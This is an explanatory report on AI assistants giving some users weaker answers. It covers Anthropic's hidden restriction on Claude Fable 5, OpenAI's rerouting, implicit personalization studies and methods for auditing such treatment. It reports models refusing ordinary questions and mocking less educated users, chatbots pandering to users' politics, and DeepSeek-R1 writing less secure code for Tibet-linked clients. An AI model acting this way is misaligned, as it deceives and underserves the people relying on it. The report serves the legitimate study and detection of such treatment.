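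Critics objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quoted several who did not oppose AI safety work in general. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the policy "massively and profoundly raises the status" of the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that the policy would hinder people building AI to fight cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic's examples did not cover medical research, but someone training a model for it could not have known whether the restriction applied.

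Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models, objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, even oversensitive ones, but accused it of misleading users about this one. He also asked why the company had not used a classifier and a fallback, as it did for cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic backed down on 10 June and apologised, telling reporters, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Requests that its safeguards flagged as frontier development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the system card the next day to describe the change. In its apps, a notice tells the user which model answered. Software developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason and can choose to have another model answer automatically.

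Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the restriction, in a statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). It said that people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so making one robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which the company said had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake).

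Anthropic warned that the change might cause more false positives, and its new description gives no estimate of how many requests the safeguard affects. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, thought its safeguards were already "a little too trigger-happy". More people may therefore have received a weaker model than under the hidden version.

But the hidden version also caused problems for people whose answers it never changed. Anyone who worked on AI and got a poor answer had to wonder whether Fable 5 had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened it. Testing would not easily have settled this, because outsiders would struggle to detect a change to three requests in 10,000. After the reversal, people who saw no notice could assume they were getting the full model if they trusted Anthropic. Some developers had reason to be wary, because they had complained earlier in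 the year that unannounced changes to Claude Code made it worse.

### Safety or competition

Fable 5's restriction resembles a damaged good in that Anthropic deliberately made its product worse. But sorting buyers does not explain the restriction. Anthropic did not offer the weakened answers at a lower price to attract new customers, and whether a request was restricted depended on its subject, not on the user's plan.

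Anthropic justified the restriction on safety grounds. The system card cited a February 2026 risk report, in which the company worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic published this concern months before releasing Fable 5, so it did not invent the argument to defend the restriction. But it admitted it was unsure how serious the risk was. A spokesperson also cited national security, saying that the United States and its allies led in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Claude should not help adversaries catch up.

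Critics attributed the restriction to competition, and Lambert called the policy "market entrenchment". Any frontier model developer it slowed down would be an actual or potential rival to Anthropic. The company's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, a rule it described as standard in the industry, and the card presented the safeguard partly as a way to enforce that rule. Just over a week before the release, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

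Howard's objection fits the competition reading, because a company that wanted to slow AI development in general would restrict itself too. Anthropic could reply that it was worried about developers with weaker safeguards than its own. But under the restriction as Anthropic described it, careful and reckless laboratories would have received the same weakened answers to the same request. However, a company that wanted only to hold back its rivals would have had little reason to announce the policy or to leave most AI research unrestricted.

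Either motive could have led to the same restriction, and Anthropic may well have had both. Neither explains why the restriction had to be secret. A visible fallback would also have kept the full model from competitors, and Anthropic was already using one for cybersecurity and biology, where people have at least as much reason to probe the safeguards. Anthropic's own account suggests that the main advantage of secrecy was a faster release.

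### A hidden mark in Claude Code

Claude Code used a hidden mark to flag users who seemed to have links to China, which was a guess about the user rather than the request. The Decoder reports that the release notes did not mention the feature and that the user who exposed it said Anthropic had scrambled the code to hide it from simple text searches. That user called the check a "fundamental violation of user trust" because Claude Code can read a user's files and run commands on their machine. They also doubted that the check would stop a skilled attacker.

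Anthropic had described the problem it was trying to solve in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of training their own models on the results. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

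No public evidence shows that the mark changed anyone's answers. The Decoder describes it only as a signal that Anthropic could read. In its February post, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's output less useful for distillation without making it worse for legitimate customers. Such safeguards would deliberately make answer quality differ by user, but Anthropic did not say they would rely on this mark. Shihipar, the Anthropic employee who explained the feature, said the company had since introduced stronger protections but did not describe them.

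The check could easily have flagged the wrong person, because a computer set to Shanghai time indicates where someone is or usually is, not what they are doing. An engineer on a business trip to Shanghai whose employer routes traffic through a proxy would have matched it. If Anthropic had used the mark to weaken answers, that engineer would have had no way to find out or object.

The possible motives are much the same as for Fable 5. Anthropic argues that models built by unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that foreign governments could use them for surveillance or cyberattacks. Anthropic also loses money if a rival can copy in weeks what took it years to develop. This competitive motive is easier to sympathise with here, because Anthropic was trying to stop people from taking its work under false pretences, while Fable 5's restriction also affected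 paying customers who did their own research.

### Rerouting with notice at OpenAI

OpenAI faced a similar problem in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the company's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under its own framework for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers screened traffic for suspicious activity, and high-risk traffic was sent to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic but gave no figure.

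OpenAI announced the policy and began telling users when it applied to them, first in a test version of its command-line tool. It promised notices in its other software within days. Developers could also see in their request logs which model had answered. Until the notices arrived, some users may have received the weaker model without realising it.

OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers would sometimes flag legitimate work or work unrelated to security. This is hard to avoid when the same request can serve opposite purposes. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI gave the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to break into it. The company conceded that such restrictions had historically hindered people working in good faith.

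Users could report a mistake through the software, or regain access to the stronger model by joining a programme called Trusted Access. Individuals had to verify their identity to join, and companies could ask OpenAI to approve a whole team. Researchers who needed even fewer restrictions could apply to a separate, invitation-only programme.

Users here get better service by identifying themselves, rather like a student who shows a card at a cinema to get a lower price. But a student without the card can still see the film at the normal price, whereas a security researcher who had been flagged by mistake and did not want to give OpenAI proof of identity stayed on the weaker model. OpenAI also began by checking whole accounts, so a false positive could affect a user's later work as well. It said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

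### The four questions applied

| Case | Did the user choose it? | Can the user see it? | Can the user contest it? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid plans | Yes | Mostly | By changing plan or provider | The provider, and often users with less money |
| Prices by country | No | Yes | No | The provider, and buyers where prices are lower |
| Fable 5, hidden restriction | No | No | No | Anthropic as a competitor; the public, if the safety argument is right |
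| Fable 5, visible fallback | No | Yes | More easily, since they know it happened | The same |
| Claude Code's mark | No | No | No | Anthropic; the public, if it prevented dangerous copying |
| OpenAI's rerouting | No | Yes, once notices arrived | Yes, by reporting a mistake or proving identity | Potential victims of hacking |

A provider that acts on a guess about misuse can hardly let users choose their own service terms, since nobody would choose to be treated as a suspect. It can still tell them what it has done. Users who know that Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.2 answered can treat the answer with more caution, complain or try a rival's model. Otherwise, they may build on a weakened answer and blame themselves when the result is poor.

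Who gains is the hardest question to answer from outside. Competition is a weak explanation for OpenAI's rerouting, because security researchers are mostly its customers rather than its rivals, and it gave them a way to get the stronger model back. For biology, Anthropic similarly planned to give vetted users access to abilities that Fable 5 withholds. It could do the same for frontier AI development. It would be good evidence for the safety explanation if Anthropic admitted competitors that could show they had adequate safeguards. The competition explanation would look much stronger if it refused every competitor, however careful.

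## Answers that change with the user's apparent identity although nobody chose it

People at Anthropic and OpenAI decided to give some users a weaker model, and they could reverse that decision. Many other differences between assistants' answers probably arise without anyone deciding on them. In implicit personalization, the model infers traits from a user's name, wording or choice of subject and changes its answer in response, although the user did not ask for this and nobody at the provider wrote a rule for it.

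### Four explanations for one answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant to suggest a hotel in Chicago and mentions in passing that they drive a delivery van. The assistant lists only cheap hotels. If the user had asked for a room under $100, this would be requested personalization. If the provider had worked out what van drivers will pay and chosen recommendations to earn the most from them, this would be steering for profit, which works much like price discrimination.

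Another possibility is statistical discrimination, judging a person by the average of a group they belong to. A travel company would do this if its staff looked up what van drivers usually spend and told the assistant to show them rooms at that price. Even if the staff meant well and the average was correct, the assistant would still mislead a driver who wanted somewhere special for an anniversary.

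In implicit personalization, the model lists cheap hotels for a delivery driver because it learned in training to associate delivery drivers with saving money. The driver may be no better off than under statistical discrimination, but nobody checked whether the association was accurate or decided that it should affect the answer.

Outsiders often cannot tell the four cases apart, because the list of hotels looks the same in each. *Stereotype or Personalization?*, the title of a 2025 paper by Kantharuban and colleagues, names the problem. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) report in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* that the paper found some users may get worse recommendations of neighbourhoods and colleges because of their ethnicity. Kearney and colleagues add that an earlier version of the paper found no significant difference between users writing in African American English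 and in standard American English. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because a user who mentions their ethnicity may welcome a neighbourhood where many people share it, or may only care about the rent.

Memory makes it even harder to tell whether users chose to have a fact about them used. Columbia Journalism Review describes an analysis of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 people, which found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked. These people may have stated every fact in them without wanting the assistant to use it. *Tailored to you* (2026), which studied the effects of personalized models over time, avoided part of this difficulty by telling the models to use only what participants had provided. The paper therefore calls the effect of inferred traits "an important gap".

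### What training could teach a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. In that text, how people write is related to who they are and how others reply to them. A novelist may have a farmhand's friends answer him in dialect, and a website for parents recommends different films from a website for students. A model has to learn such patterns to predict text well, whether or not they lead to good advice.

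Providers then train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) suggests, but does not test, two ways this could harm less educated users. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so the model may learn to give such people less accurate answers. It may also learn to refuse when it might otherwise misinform someone.

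Later training can also reduce the problem. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards preferred answers. Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less frequent afterwards. In one example, the user asked "What is 44:4". Before this stage, GPT-4o mini's answer was about a ratio of adults to infants when the user was named Melissa, and about chromosomes when the user was named Anthony. Afterwards, both users got the answer that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

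### Weaker answers for less educated users

Poole-Dayan and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3, all long superseded. They placed a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. In one experiment they wrote pairs of biographies that differed only in education. The table shows how many science questions each model answered correctly, counting refusals as incorrect.

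| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude's result for the less educated Iranian is the most striking. Llama's results are harder to interpret, because it did worse with any biography than with none, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. The extra text alone may have lowered its scores. GPT-4's scores barely changed here, though they fell two or three percentage points in another experiment with different biographies of less educated people.

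Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. For example, it would not tell one such user on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, and suggested asking a doctor. The researchers judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronizing or mocking. Some replies imitated the user's broken English. This looks more like a model continuing a text in the same style than a judgment about what the user needed.

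The biographies probably exaggerate the effect. A language model wrote most of them, and the researchers acknowledge that the biographies may be caricatures. In one, "Jimmy", from a small town in Texas, says he "didn't get much schoolin'" and likes to whittle wood. Few people would say this before asking a science question.

In a more recent study on quitting smoking by Yousefi and colleagues, most models gave self-described experts fewer basic facts than novices, which is partly the opposite of the 2024 pattern. Leaving out what an expert presumably knows is easier to defend than giving a villager a wrong answer, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that the earlier pattern persists.

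### Changing only the user's name

Eloundou and colleagues tested a smaller cue, the user's name, in more ordinary requests. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so they took the first messages of real chats and generated replies as if the user had a different name. They used six older OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o1 families and had GPT-4o compare the replies.

The study found no significant differences by gender or race in the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers. In random English chats, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest when users asked for a story, at more than 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1% for the others.

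The differences that did occur could disappear after a small change in wording. One user had asked for "5 simple projects for ece", an abbreviation that can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects about 95% of the time if the user was called Anthony, but only about half the time if the user was called Ashley. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time for both names.

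These results are more reassuring than MIT's, but they cover much less of what a user reveals. A name doesn't show how someone writes or what they talk about, and the researchers examined only replies to a first message. Their automated judge's ratings correlated well with human ratings for gender stereotypes (0.86) but poorly for stereotypes of Hispanic users (0.34). Outsiders cannot repeat the main analysis because the chats are private.

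### Salary, medical, legal and benefits advice

Kearney and colleagues took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, and added a new question to the end of each, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom or what starting salary to request for a job. They wrote the questions so that the answer should not depend on who was asking, and a doctor checked the medical ones.

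The researchers tested Llama 3 (the 70-billion-parameter version) and Alibaba's Qwen3, and found differences in every subject:

- **Salary:** Both models suggested lower salaries to non-White users than to White users. Llama suggested higher ones to women than to men. The largest average gap was just over $400 a year.
- **Medicine:** Both were more likely to tell most non-White groups to seek care, and less likely to tell older people to.
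- **Law:** Llama gave women more favourable answers about their rights than men. Qwen gave Black users more favourable answers than White users, and people of mixed ethnicity less favourable ones.
- **Benefits:** Both were less likely to tell women that they qualified for government benefits, although the rules did not depend on gender.

These differences do not look like crude statistical discrimination. American women earn less than men on average, so a model that applied real averages would probably suggest lower salaries to women.

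The paper's most alarming figure, that the models responded differently to some groups in more than half of the questions on a subject, counts any statistically significant change in the probability of "Yes". A test on thousands of conversations may detect a rise from 70% to 72%, though nearly everyone still gets the same answer. For medicine and law, the researchers had also kept the questions each model was least certain about, where a slight influence has the most effect.

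Neplenbroek and colleagues reran the test on three other models, including Qwen3.6 from 2026, and recorded the answers themselves. They used the same conversations plus 26,521 more. Group differences were often significant but small. Where salaries differed significantly, the gap between the most distant groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. On the other subjects, the models answered at most 2.5 questions in 50 differently.

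Individual conversations mattered far more and could change the suggested salary by as much as $20,000. The best predictor was what the person had been talking about. The models told people who had asked about luxury travel to request higher salaries, and people who had mentioned a tight budget or a job search to request lower ones. The researchers could not explain why talking about pets made the models more likely to recommend seeing a doctor.

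The models also seem to have seldom been able to identify the user's traits. When the researchers asked a stronger model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, to guess seven traits from a conversation, it did better than always naming the most common group on only two, gender and English proficiency. Simple detectors trained on two smaller models' internal activity did only slightly better than chance.

Groups can still get different answers because they talk about different subjects. For example, younger people discussed job searches more often and got slightly lower salary suggestions. Similarly, Staples's pricing by distance to a rival's store affected poorer areas more, although the company may never have looked at income.

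But the subject explains only part of the pattern. Including it in the analysis reduced the already small apparent influence of demographic traits by only about 14%. Google's Gemma still suggested salaries that differed by about $1,500 on average between two people who had discussed the same broad subject, compared with $1,680 between people who had discussed different ones. Much of the variation in these answers may be closer to noise than to any inference about the user.

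The direction of the effects also varies. Kearney and colleagues found that older users got lower salary suggestions, whereas in the newer test younger users did. The effects also depend on the kind of cue. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that models' responses to names and to stated identities are more like each other than like their responses to conversation histories, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) concludes that such cues are not interchangeable.

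### Political tailoring

Politics produced larger differences. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model play people with five political outlooks, from far left to far right. The model argued with ChatGPT (running on GPT-4o) and xAI's Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines, without naming its ideology. The chatbots moved towards the simulated user's opening position in 60% to 90% of conversations.

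After each conversation, the researchers asked the same factual questions, including whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US presidential election. ChatGPT gave a plain "no" to more than 85% of the liberal and centrist users but only 60% to 70% of the far-right ones, who more often got a reply that first acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations". On the causes of global warming and on whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT's answers hardly varied with the user's politics.

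The tailoring extended to recommendations. Grok suggested the economist Thomas Piketty's books only to far-left users. ChatGPT gave far-left users 39% of its health-food and vegan restaurant recommendations, when an even split among the five outlooks would have been 20%. Nobody had mentioned food, so this is a clearer case of implicit personalization than the political answers, which a chatbot could give by agreeing with what it had just read, without inferring anything about the user.

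Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as a ceiling, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. The DeepSeek model was also used to judge when it had won an argument. As a check, the researchers examined 7,674 real political conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They scored the wording of both sides from −1 for entirely liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker", to +1 for entirely conservative ones, such as "illegal immigrant". When a user's score was one point higher, the chatbot's was 0.32 points higher on average. The mirroring therefore occurs outside the laboratory too, although people may simply find it natural for a reply to repeat their terms.

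### Insecure code for a client in Tibet

An irrelevant detail can also affect the quality of technical work. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and added a phrase to the system prompt saying who the code was for. Without the phrase, 19% of the code had severe security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the phrase said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

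The company calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%. It is also one result out of 121 combinations of phrases. Each combination produced 250 programs, so the Tibetan figure means 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. That difference alone could be partly luck. The evidence is stronger for the broader finding that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China) led to significantly less secure code. An AI judge assessed the programs and agreed with a human expert on 91% of a sample of 85.

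DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the program in detail in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model without DeepSeek's app or any filter, so the refusals must have come from training.

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply, and the model may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. That association could then have spread to unrelated work. In a similar effect called emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere.

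This explanation is plausible, partly because refusing a request would satisfy a censor, while hiding a flaw in a control system would not. On this account, someone chose the political training but not its effect on the code. But the programmer could not have told whether that effect was intended. A client in Tibet would have received weaker code without being told, much as some AI researchers would have under the hidden restriction on Claude Fable 5.

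The phrases described the client, not necessarily the user. A programmer in Berlin who mentioned a Tibetan client would have got the worse code, while a Tibetan programmer who did not mention Tibet would not. The experiment therefore shows that mentioning a group can lower the quality of an answer, but not that the model inferred the user's identity.

### Finding the signal inside a model

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the effect in the models' internal activity. They used GPT-4o to write pairs of conversations that differed only in that one hinted at the user's race, gender or age, such as by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration or using teenage slang. Both ended with a request for five films. The researchers ran 50 pairs for each of nine demographic groups through five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

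As a model reads, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers took that list at the end of the request and measured how far the hints had moved it:

s = ‖A(hints) − A(no hints)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

Here A is the list of numbers for each text, and the double bars mean its overall size. A larger s means the hints changed the model's internal state more.

In the conditions with the clearest effects, s was larger for the pairs whose film recommendations differed more, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models, but hints that the user was White changed them in none, perhaps because the default recommendations were already suited to White users.

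The researchers then tried to remove the signal. They averaged the change over many pairs to get a single direction, v, and altered the model's internal state, h, as it wrote:

h′ = h − α(v·h)v

The term v·h measures how much of that direction is present. Setting α to 1 removes it exactly. Higher values reverse the signal, and at 5, the highest value tested, the reversed signal is four times as strong as the original.

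At that setting, Qwen3 8B recommended fewer films associated with the user's apparent race, and their share fell by about 13 percentage points in conversations that also hinted at age. The same change in a random direction had almost no effect. Telling the model to ignore demographics was generally less effective, and with one model it sometimes made the problem worse. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by at most 2.8 points.

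Removing one trait's influence without disturbing another's was harder. In Mistral 7B, suppressing the gender signal cut gender-associated films by 17 percentage points and left race-associated ones almost unchanged, but in Qwen3 8B, suppressing the race signal also reduced age-associated films by 10 percentage points. Some of this influence may be worth keeping. Yan and colleagues point out that a child should get films suitable for children.

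Their experiment could not separate a user's identity from the subject of the conversation. If someone mentions Kwanzaa and the model recommends films about Black families, it may have inferred that the user is Black, or it may just have continued with the subject of Kwanzaa. The internal signal would look the same either way. Neplenbroek and colleagues found the same uncertainty in real conversations. Some of what researchers call implicit personalization may therefore involve no inference about a person. The researchers also did not check whether the trait could still be read from the model afterwards, so they may have hidden the signal instead of erasing it.

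### Why profit does not explain most of this

The models changed their advice even when they could barely guess who the user was. In the economic account of price discrimination, a provider first tells users apart and then sells more to those who seem able to pay, and neither step describes these results well.

Some of the effects are in the direction a profit-seeking company would choose. Most of the models in Wu and colleagues' experiment recommended the expensive sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off. ChatGPT also suggested pricier restaurants to conservative users than to liberal ones, but the averages differed by less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale.

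In most other cases, the company could make no extra profit from the people who lost out. Anthropic gained nothing when Claude 3 Opus refused to answer an Iranian villager's science question. Meta gains nothing when Llama tells a woman that she does not qualify for a benefit, and DeepSeek gains nothing from a flaw in a Tibetan client's software. The worse answers are not damaged goods either, since these users had no better version to buy and did not know that theirs was worse.

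Llama 3's answers also favoured women on some questions and men on others, and it is hard to see a commercial motive for that combination. It gave women higher salary suggestions and more favourable legal answers than men, but was less likely to tell them that they qualified for benefits.

Political agreement is the most likely exception. People may return more often to a chatbot that agrees with them, and a provider earns more from users who return. *AI Pandering* describes these chatbots as optimized for engagement, though its experiments did not test why they agreed. Training a model on the answers that people rate most highly could produce this agreement even if the provider never decided to flatter conservatives or liberals.

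## How different treatment can be detected

Two shoppers who compare their screens can see that one is paying $4.79 for eggs and the other $3.99. They may not know why the prices differ, but they can tell which is worse. Comparing two answers from an AI assistant is harder. Because a model picks each word partly by chance, the answers would probably differ even if the same person had asked twice.

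Some services let developers switch this randomness off, but answers may still differ. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 requests to several services running two open models. With the randomness off, the answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

Answers also differ in many ways at once. One may be more accurate but less polite, or more cautious but less complete. Someone has to decide which qualities matter and then judge the answers on them. Judges disagree, as Maier and colleagues found when they had three models judge the same replies about flights.

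### A counterfactual audit, step by step

In a counterfactual audit, an auditor sends the same request many times, changes only the user's apparent identity, and compares the results. For example, an auditor could test whether an assistant gives hairdressers less complete advice than surgeons about disputing an electricity bill.

1. Fix the request. Every version uses the same wording, model and settings, and the auditor sends them all in the same period in case the provider updates the model. A good audit repeats the whole procedure with many different requests, since a result for one may not hold for others.
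2. Vary one identity cue. Half the requests begin "I'm a hairdresser" and half "I'm a surgeon". A third version with an irrelevant sentence of similar length shows whether extra text alone changes the answer.
3. Repeat each version many times, in a new conversation each time.
4. Run identical pairs. The auditor also compares two batches of answers to the surgeon, which can differ only by chance. Hannak and colleagues did the same with their twin blank browsers.
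5. Score blind. The auditor lists in advance the steps a complete answer should mention, and removes phrases such as "as a surgeon" from the answers before anyone scores them. If a model does the scoring, people check a sample of its scores.
6. Correct for many comparisons. An auditor who tests 20 occupations that make no difference, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons.

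Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) used much of this design in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*. They asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice with 30 prompts, each preceded by one of eight self-descriptions, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". Neither model refused anyone, so an audit that counted only refusals would have found equal treatment. But GPT-4 hedged significantly more with younger men, using words such as "might" and "could" more often.

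Counting words from a fixed list avoids disagreements between judges, though it can't show whether the caution was justified. The researchers also generated only one answer for each combination of prompt and self-description. Averaging over 30 prompts reduces the effect of chance, but without repeating any combination they could not measure how much GPT-4's hedging varies when the user stays the same.

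### How many requests an audit needs

CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1, which found severe flaws in 19% of its code by default and 27.2% when the client was in Tibet, shows how large an audit has to be. Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of programs needed in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

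where p₁ and p₂ are the two flaw rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With rates of 0.19 and 0.272, n is about 414. With 250 programs in each group, the auditor would detect the difference only about 59% of the time.

Detecting smaller differences requires much larger samples. If mentioning Tibet raised the flaw rate by only half as much, to 23.1%, the auditor would need about 1,550 programs in each group. Testing many phrases also requires larger samples, because with 121 comparisons and no real differences, the auditor would expect about six false alarms. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by 121 corrects for this but raises the sample needed to detect the original difference from 414 to about 1,010 programs in each group. More attempts at the same 50 programming tasks would not show whether the result holds for other tasks.

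Treatment that affects few requests is harder still to detect. Anthropic estimated that its hidden restriction on Claude Fable 5 would affect 0.03% of traffic, or 3 requests in 10,000. The chance that n random requests all miss it is (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ, so an auditor would need about 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of encountering the restriction at least once.

A single encounter with the restriction would prove nothing, because one weak answer looks like an ordinary mistake. If the restriction raised the rate of bad answers from 19% to 27.2%, as in the Tibetan case, an auditor would need about 414 affected answers to show the increase. Collecting them would take about 1.4 million random requests, and the auditor would have to be able to tell which answers were affected. Otherwise, they would have to compare the overall rates of bad answers with and without the restriction, which would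 take about four billion requests in each group. They would also need an unrestricted copy of the model, which the public did not have.

An auditor who knows what triggers a restriction can detect it much more easily by sending only requests of that kind. Critics of Fable 5 could have done this because Anthropic had named the restricted subject. The original system card, as quoted by Willison, also said the affected traffic was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the restriction would have affected at least 30% of their requests. A typical customer could have examined years of their own requests without finding an affected one.

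### When different cues give different results

An auditor must also choose how to signal the user's identity, and two papers from January 2026 show that this choice can change the result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models. They signalled that a user was Black or White, and male or female, through a first name, a stated identity or earlier conversations. To signal race, they also rewrote requests in African American English.

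In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two cues for race gave opposite results about which group got more favourable answers, by more than chance would explain. The same was true of gender. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the difference 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority is only a point of comparison, since nobody knows which cue gives the right result. Some of these conflicts involve tiny differences, because names and past conversations usually produced almost no gap between Black and White users.

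The models often did not identify the group a cue was meant to signal. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.3% of the time when they had stated their race. It did so 9.7% of the time from dialect, 8.6% to 35.6% from names, depending on the list of names used, and less than 2% from past conversations. OLMo 2, an open model, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, but dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in any other model's, so it was evidently reacting to the wording itself.

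In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six cues to a user's identity across seven models and 10.5 million responses. They tested for differences by age, gender and race on each of eight tasks, for a total of 24 combinations. Names in the system prompt produced significant differences in only one combination, real conversation histories in nine, and identities stated by the user in 20. In seven of those nine, no other cue produced exactly the same differences between groups as the conversation histories.

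Weeber and colleagues also report very strong correlations between the results for different cues, at 0.91 to 0.96, while Tonneau and colleagues found much weaker agreement, about 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. These findings are compatible because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes that each cue caused. An audit of unequal treatment is meant to detect those changes, so the lower figures are more relevant.

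These results limit what auditors can conclude from any single audit. An auditor who varies names can conclude that a model suggests lower salaries to people with certain names, but not that it does so to women in general. Similarly, OpenAI's finding that a user's name hardly affected the quality of answers is little evidence about the effect of dialect. Studies that use stated identities, such as the one on quitting smoking, may overstate how differently models treat people who never describe themselves, possibly because a model takes the description as a request to use it. Both papers recommend using several cues, though testing four takes roughly four times as many requests as testing one. Tonneau and colleagues add that auditors should report the result for each cue separately instead of averaging them.

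### Testing which model answered

Researchers have developed a different kind of test for customers who suspect that a service is not running the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a batch of answers from the service, A, with a batch from a trusted copy of the model, B:

D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2S(A, B)

Here S is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt, measured by how many positions contain the same text. If both batches come from the same model, an answer in A resembles those in B as much as it resembles others in A, so D is close to zero. To allow for chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the batches many times and recalculates D each time. If the real D is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the two sources probably differ.

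In simulations with an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected altered models a median of 77.4% of the time. The alterations included quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to reduce running costs. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 versions of Meta's Llama models sold by nine companies in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from Meta's originals. A difference does not necessarily mean worse answers, since on programming tasks the size of the measured difference, D, was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy.

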